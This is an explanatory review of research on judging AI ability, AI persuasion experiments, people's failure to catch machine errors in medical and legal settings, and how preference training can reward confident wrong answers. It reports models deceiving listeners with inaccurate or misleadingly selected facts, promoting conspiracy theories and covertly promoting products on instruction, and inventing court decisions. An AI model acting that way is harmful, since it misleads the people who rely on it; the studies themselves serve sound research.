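Models from 2026 show similar gaps on harder material. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models' failed proofs often contained trivial errors of logic. When the researchers later asked Gemini 3.1 about one of these faulty steps in isolation, it rejected the step and gave a counterexample. A beginner would usually make the same mistake both times, so a teacher could find the gap by asking about it directly. Asking the model directly makes it seem better at logic than its proofs show it to be.

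*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) set problems in worlds with altered laws of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had five attempts each, and none passed the whole test. Typically, a model named the altered law correctly and then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. Fifteen attempts at one test is a small sample, and people might slip back into familiar physics too.

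More knowledge can even cause such errors. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers made definitions of software terms false, and every model they tested missed the problem in 69 of them. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The researchers think the reasoning models filled in missing details from what they knew, which hid the omission. ELIZA's users similarly supplied the meaning that its replies lacked.

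The strongest recent models are more consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8% of the time on single tries and scored 83.4% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across families of related questions. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, scored 63.0% and 8.4%. One right answer is therefore a fairly good sign that GPT-6 Astra will answer similar questions correctly, but only weak evidence that GPT-6 Luna will. Someone who has seen only one right answer from each model could not tell which is more consistent.

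### The AI effect

People can also give a machine too little credit. Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper with the saying that "to explain is to explain away". Once someone understands how a program works, he wrote, they think "I could have written that" and move the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curiosities. Others later named this habit the AI effect. People treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it, then decide it never needed intelligence.

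People are sometimes right to change their minds about what a skill shows. Many once expected that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be intelligent in other ways too. Deep Blue beat him but could do nothing else, so they learned that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence. It would have been a mistake to conclude that Deep Blue wasn't really good at chess.

Whether an explanation of how a program works should lower our opinion of it depends on what the explanation reveals. ELIZA's rules show that its replies don't depend on what most of the user's words mean, so we can predict that it will fail when the meaning matters. AlphaZero's training and search explain why it wins, and knowing how they work gives us no reason to expect worse moves, just as learning about neurons gives us no reason to think less of a grandmaster.

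People may also value the same work less when they learn that a machine produced it. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written replies to people's accounts of their problems made them feel more heard than replies from other people did, but that people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. This reaction may be reasonable, since someone who wants another person's attention has lost something if no person was listening. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the label that the reply described their situation less accurately.

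### Unfair tests and unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers often apply human standards to machines without good reason. They distinguish performance (how well a system does on a test) from competence (what it could do under ideal conditions). A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student may fail because of nerves. Researchers readily suspect that a model has performed well without competence, but Millière and Rathkopf think they too seldom consider that a model may have failed despite having it.

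One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where the verb must agree with a noun many words earlier. People beat language models in the original experiment, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. OpenAI similarly found that changing two settings greatly improved its models' scores on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

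This defence could excuse any failure, because there is always some obstacle to blame. In one dispute, models did well on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABD, what does IJK become?" (the answer is IJL). They did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet, which suggested that they had not grasped the general idea. Defenders answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which models did badly without a programming tool. Researchers can test such a defence by removing the suspected obstacle, without giving away the answer, and checking whether the score recovers.

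*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could work out what characters in a story believe and then use this to answer further questions. A Llama model recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the further questions correctly. Help in the prompt or extra training partly closed such gaps. So in some of these failures the models had the ability but didn't use it, though the extra training may also have taught them something new.

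Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a successful method because it isn't the human one. A model with a general method that works for any numbers can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that memorised a table of sums can't, because it would fail on a sum outside the table. Critics might reply that human thinking is the only undisputed example of intelligence we have, and that models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point for the search, but not as a condition that every intelligent system must meet. If we define an ability as something a brain does, no experiment could show that a machine has it.

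An unfamiliar method can still be a warning sign. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and AI models gave for solving visual puzzles. Among the rules that worked, 19% of the models' (158 of 844) and 5% of people's (122 of 2,334) missed the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. Such a rule may be a good alternative or a shortcut that happens to fit the examples. New puzzles on which it and the designers' rule give different answers would show which it is.

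A researcher who wants to know what a model is capable of should remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. But a hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know how well it works with the prompts busy doctors actually write, because a model that succeeds only with better prompts is little use to them.

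## Can a machine persuade people better than people can?

In text conversations, current language models change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to change the opinions of 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers published their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

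### Measuring a change of mind

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue using three scales from 0 to 100. Their attitude score was the average of the three ratings. They then exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI that argued for the position, without being told which it was. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Afterward, the participant repeated the ratings.

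Ratings can drift even without any persuasion, for example because people have had more time to think. Other participants therefore had a neutral chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the researchers compared the two groups:

persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the neutral chat

The researchers also adjusted for the issue and people's starting attitudes. If similar people end at 63 after arguing with the AI and at 50 after the neutral chat, the AI's effect is 13 percentage points.

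The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that were told to rely on facts and evidence. The table compares them with four groups of people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

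The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 laypeople who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

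The debaters' effect was 3.6 points larger than the laypeople's, so skill matters, but the AI's lead over the debaters was even larger. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

An average could hide a few people who are better than the AI. The researchers found no sign of such people, although each debater had only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely. Their main method also pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes exceptional people harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would usually count as statistically significant. If everyone had been as good as the AI, about 16 would have done so by chance.

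### Coaching the debaters

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any given point in an old conversation.

The people learned to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. They had only eight hours to learn from it, though, while professional Go players have trained with KataGo for years.

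### Winning by volume

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At their pace, the debaters would need more than eight minutes to write a reply that long.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the length and speed of the AI's replies explained its lead over coached debaters by limiting both to human levels. Under these limits, the AI averaged 55 words a reply and waited 92 seconds before sending. Its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

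The AI didn't argue better than the debaters when it had to write as little as they did. The debaters may even have used their words slightly better, since they had the same effect in shorter conversations, writing about 280 words in each compared with the restricted AI's 350 or so. However, the experiment changed length and delay together, so it's unclear which mattered more. The delay could have mattered because a pause of a minute and a half gives the other person time to think of objections.

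The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to its writing speed, which lets it make more claims. They counted checkable statements of fact and found about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. The debaters made about three before coaching and between four and five afterwards. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining advantage for the AI.

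The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have led by nearly two points, which is borderline consistent with the data. The researchers also did not randomly assign how many claims each persuader made, so something else that comes with claims, such as detail, may account for part of the effect.

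Another possible explanation is that models sound more certain. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, linked the success of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". But the AI systems that beat the debaters used fewer such words than people did, so this can't explain their lead.

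The data fit three explanations of how a large number of claims could persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items.

Listeners have little chance to check what they hear. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and checking each one for a minute would take longer than the conversation. A person who can hold only a few items in mind will have forgotten most of the claims by the end.

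Persuasion still requires some intelligence. A chess engine could not produce 37 relevant claims about immigration, or follow what the other person says about it. But broad knowledge and very fast writing were enough in this experiment, which gave no sign that the AI understood its listeners better than the debaters did or had better judgement about which argument to use.

### What makes a model more persuasive

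A year earlier, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had suggested in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that AI might overtake even elite persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. Their three experiments varied the AI instead of its human rivals. They involved 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues, and models ranging from very small to the largest then available.

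| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

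The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from about six points to nine, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

The small model wrote the messages, but a version of GPT-4o, a much more capable model, chose which ones people saw. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that persuasion needs much less general ability than other tasks do.

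Techniques that people use to build understanding did surprisingly badly. Telling the AI to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to ask about their experiences and listen, made it less persuasive than telling it "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling it to use facts worked best of the eight instructions the researchers tried.

### The cost in accuracy

In the same experiments, researchers checked 466,769 of the AI's claims, mostly with a model that could search the web. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's. Of the claims checked, 81% were more accurate than not.

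Accuracy fell in the conditions that persuaded best. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

The average AI in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations made 22, of which 30% were inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, a larger difference than the percentages alone suggest.

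The falsehoods themselves may not persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and starts to stretch or invent it. In the later contest with the debaters, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of all claims explained 89%, so the inaccurate claims seem to have helped too.

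### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A more direct way to compare truth with falsehood is to have the same model argue both sides of a question with a fairly clear answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

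| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so most people whose belief rose were in effect deceived. On average, models that weren't told to be accurate were about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. Participants rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

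Truth had other advantages. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post and said whether they would share it. Arguments against a theory sharply reduced the number willing to post in support of it, while arguments in favour raised that number only a little. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe in private.

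Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it refused to promote the theory or argued against it. In the rest, it was still 64% as persuasive as usual, mostly because it chose true facts that suggested a false conclusion and left out the context. An instruction to avoid false statements therefore doesn't prevent deception, and a fact-checker going sentence by sentence would find little to correct.

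When instructed to promote a theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently make a capable model resist this use, but the other three companies' models nearly always complied.

The damage was also reversible. In the first experiment, the misled participants learned in a second conversation what had been false, and their belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. One participant who began 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour was 99% sure after GPT-4o's arguments and 10% sure after the correction. Outside an experiment, though, whoever set up the deception is unlikely to correct it minutes later.

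### Facts or length?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) had an AI try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, and removed one feature of the AI's approach at a time. The full version lowered belief by 10.9 points, from about 80 to 70. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Framing the conversation as a debate, or warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, made no clear difference.

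Belief still fell by 13.8 points when the AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, which seems to contradict the idea that AI persuades better than people by writing more.

But the two findings are compatible. The shorter conversations still contained about 18 factual claims, down from 26. If claims had the same effect as in the contest with the debaters, removing eight would reduce persuasion by less than one point, and this experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. Its shortest version also gave far more information than a debater typing by hand.

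How easily people are persuaded may also depend on the kind of belief. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave may only need to learn that a rod held it out, but no single fact settles how much tax people should pay. In a follow-up experiment, one message written for the individual kept an estimated 79% of the effect that a full conversation had on belief in conspiracy theories.

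### Whether listeners can tell

Listeners in the contest between AI and human experts could barely detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much as those who heard more accurate ones.

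People resist a machine's persuasion better when they already know the answer. Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, while a partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards. Quiz takers didn't become more suspicious of human partners who did the same.

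That defence fails when people can't spot the errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used two-choice questions that people answered correctly only 47% of the time unaided. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time by the end, compared with 67% for one that was always right. Without this feedback, which people rarely get on political arguments, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so people trusted the wrong assistant at least as much as the right one.

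### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. The quiz comes fairly close to testing this, because a wrong answer cost the quiz taker money. People got 70.2% of answers right when they worked alone, 62.4% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1% when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human partners. But the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, not the trained persuaders the prediction was about.

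The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did use professionals. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate to the charity. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much.

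The ratio is less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence, because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also probably more used to speaking to people than to typing. Giving to charity costs the donor money, but it isn't clearly against their interest, since many people are glad to give.

An AI can write far more than a human adviser without changing what people do with their money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. ChatGPT-5.5 wrote about eight times as many words as human advisers did, and people found its advice more convincing. Yet average donations were £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, differences small enough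 to be due to chance. Neither kind of adviser had a goal, and both suggested similar amounts. Writing more seems to help an AI change people's decisions only when everything it writes argues for the same choice.

Commercial choices are another likely target. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When the model secretly promoted one of two investment funds, people were more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy than after reading cards that favoured one fund. The results for dietary supplements were mixed, and in one comparison the cards worked better.

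In conversations about public policy, explicitly telling Gemini to use tactics such as guilt and fear raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the replies were no more effective in those conversations, so counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to measure a model's influence.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that between 22% and 61% of people picked a sponsored book, depending on which of five set-ups was used. Random choice would give 20%. But a sponsored book may be as good as any other, so these buyers did not necessarily act against their interest.

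| Experiment | Human rivals | Most the persuaded could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Laypeople with a bonus | Pay for correct answers |
| Gifts to Save the Children | Professional canvassers | £1, perhaps gladly given |
| Investment funds | None, only printed arguments | A small bonus |
| Lottery prize | Untrained advisers with no goal | £97, and only after winning |

No experiment has combined trained rivals, a serious loss and a choice clearly against the person's interest, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow one. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagined people with simple automated tools, but the canvassers couldn't even paste in a prepared paragraph. They might have matched the machine if an AI had drafted their messages.

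The results so far therefore count against their prediction but don't refute it. When AI and people competed to persuade someone who stood to lose a little money, the AI did better, and it beat professionals by a large margin.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' detectably affected how much they gave.

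More of the effect remains after shorter periods, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect still present after a month in the 2025 experiments. The effect on conspiracy beliefs appears to last longer. Costello and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which it had hardly changed after two months. This may be because people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate, while few hear a new argument that the moon landing was fake.

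A lasting shift of one or two points could matter in a close election, but only if enough voters spent 15 minutes discussing politics with a machine. These participants were paid to do so, and they were talking to a stranger who could only type. People may listen differently to a friend or a doctor, and a good speaker has advantages in person that are lost in text. The researchers did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

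In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside such studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. He thinks that if they were superhuman persuaders in practice, the effects should be visible by now. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also doubts that the lead carries over to the real world. He includes building relationships, holding attention and shaping what a whole society takes for granted in his idea of persuasion, and a 14-minute chat doesn't measure any of these.

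Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than success in an experiment. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against very large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because a campaign using AI covertly has no reason to disclose it, and a two-point shift would be hard to separate from everything else that moves opinion.

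### Was Altman right about the order?

Altman expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. AI is probably superhuman, even in the strict sense, at changing political opinions in a typed conversation between strangers, since it beat world-champion debaters on issues they had chosen themselves. Nobody has shown that it is superhuman at persuasion in general.

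Superhuman general intelligence has not arrived by most definitions, since even the best AI agents still do worse than freelancers on most projects. So the prediction that superhuman persuasion would come first has held so far, at least for text.

However, being right about the order is not very impressive. If superhuman general intelligence means beating people at nearly everything, it includes persuasion, so it could hardly have come first. It also isn't unusual that persuasion came early. Machines surpassed people at chess decades ago and now lead in much of mathematics. The experiments with debaters began in October 2025, only months before AI began to solve famous open problems in large numbers.

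The bolder part of Altman's remark, "well before", depends on a date that nobody knows yet and on which kind of persuasion counts. AI has outperformed expert persuaders in typed debate for about a year. But there is no evidence that it has overtaken the best people at winning over a crowd, closing a difficult negotiation or talking people into ruining themselves.

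## Do people notice when a machine is wrong?

Listeners in the persuasion experiments could barely tell when a machine's claims were inaccurate. People also miss errors when a machine is used to answer questions rather than to persuade.

### What people think the machine knows

A language model computes a probability for each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, which can serve as a measure of its confidence. Users normally see only the text of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well that text conveys the model's confidence. They showed 301 Americans answers that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o had given to exam and trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

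Suppose a user reads 100 answers and is 90% sure of some and 60% sure of the others.

| User's confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

A common measure of calibration averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share right|

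For this user it is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 percentage points. If the user checks only the 40 answers that seem doubtful, they expect about six errors among the other 60, but there are 18, nearly half of all the errors.

Another measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and this user scores 0.60. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who read the models' usual explanations averaged 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that participants didn't get from the explanations.

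Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether those answers were right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across the three models, people scored 0.54 on this judgment with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

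Participants may have looked more overconfident than they would be in daily life. The researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right only about half the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overrate it on such questions. But a mix of easy and hard questions should make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, and people still did this little better than if they had guessed.

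Most participants also didn't know the subjects. On the exam questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers.

A user might check an answer by asking the model how sure it is, but the model may be overconfident because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that each of six models was more confident in an answer it had given than in an identical answer from a user, by up to 26%. Presenting the model's answer as though the user had written it reduced the overconfidence. Steven Schwartz relied on the least trustworthy form of this check when he asked ChatGPT whether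 one of the court decisions it had invented was real.

### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested language models on more serious questions. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

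When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

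Some of the models' knowledge never reached the users.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

One reason is that users left out information the model needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message was incomplete. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

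Users then omitted from their final answers about half of the relevant conditions they had seen. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so people could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

A single conversation may also give a user no sign that anything is wrong. Two people sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

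Comparing users with the models' 94.9% somewhat exaggerates what users lost, because a doctor's complete summary is easier to work from than a patient's messages. The participants were also only acting as patients, and a real patient can feel the pain and has more at stake. Newer models may ask better questions. But neither medical exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do, so higher exam scores alone wouldn't show that newer models have solved the problem.

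Experts make such mistakes too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI had less reason to check it, and they read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

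### Invented court decisions

Court records show people missing errors in their own work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had invented. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

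The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The four figures for 2026 total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database had only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin added about 230 older cases during 2026, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

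The count doesn't measure how often people miss such errors, because nobody knows how many filings use AI, and the database includes only cases where a court noticed the problem. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". Still, looking up a citation takes minutes, and in each of these cases the person who filed the document either didn't check or didn't act on the result.

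Connecting a model to real legal documents doesn't fully solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools connected to such documents still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. A model can also cite a real case for a claim that isn't in it. One British tribunal decision from November 2025, listed in Charlotin's database, involved one invented case and four misrepresented ones.

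### People and machines together

A person who misses some of a machine's errors may still do better with it than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. They compared teams of people and AI with each working alone, using a standard measure of the difference:

g = (team's average score − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

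Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Working together helped when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means the average team scored at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

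A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person alone answers 70. The person reviews the AI's answers and corrects five of the ten wrong ones, but also changes 18 of the 90 right ones to wrong ones. The team gets 90 + 5 − 18 = 77. If the person still corrected five errors, the team would beat the AI alone only if the person changed fewer than five right answers to wrong ones. With a more accurate AI, the person would have to be even better at telling which answers are wrong.

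Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people who use it, but on many of the tasks in these experiments, the people using AI would have done better by copying its answers.

The newer result has some weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the −0.35 comes from a small part of the evidence. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also makes the standard slightly too hard to meet, because the higher score is partly luck and people starting a task may not know whether they or the machine will do better.

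Teams did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This makes sense if each takes the part it is better at, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Training on what raters prefer

Companies use people's judgements to train language models, so errors that people miss can affect how the models behave. In preference training, a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that fits the raters' choices between pairs of answers:

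chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This works like the Elo formula for chess, with answers in place of players. The company then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for changing its behavior too much.

The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy raises an answer's score only if raters notice it and care about it. Mistakes that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out. But if most raters share a bias, such as trusting a confident tone, the reward model learns to score answers with the same bias.

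Training can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, a correct but hesitant one and a wrong but confident one, and that 60% of raters prefer the wrong one. The reward model will score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In a standard version of the training, the best possible result multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by

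e^(difference in score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for change. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that used to give the wrong answer 10% of the time would now give it about 86% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the right one.

In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, preference training raised the rate at which human raters accepted wrong answers on a reading task by 24%.

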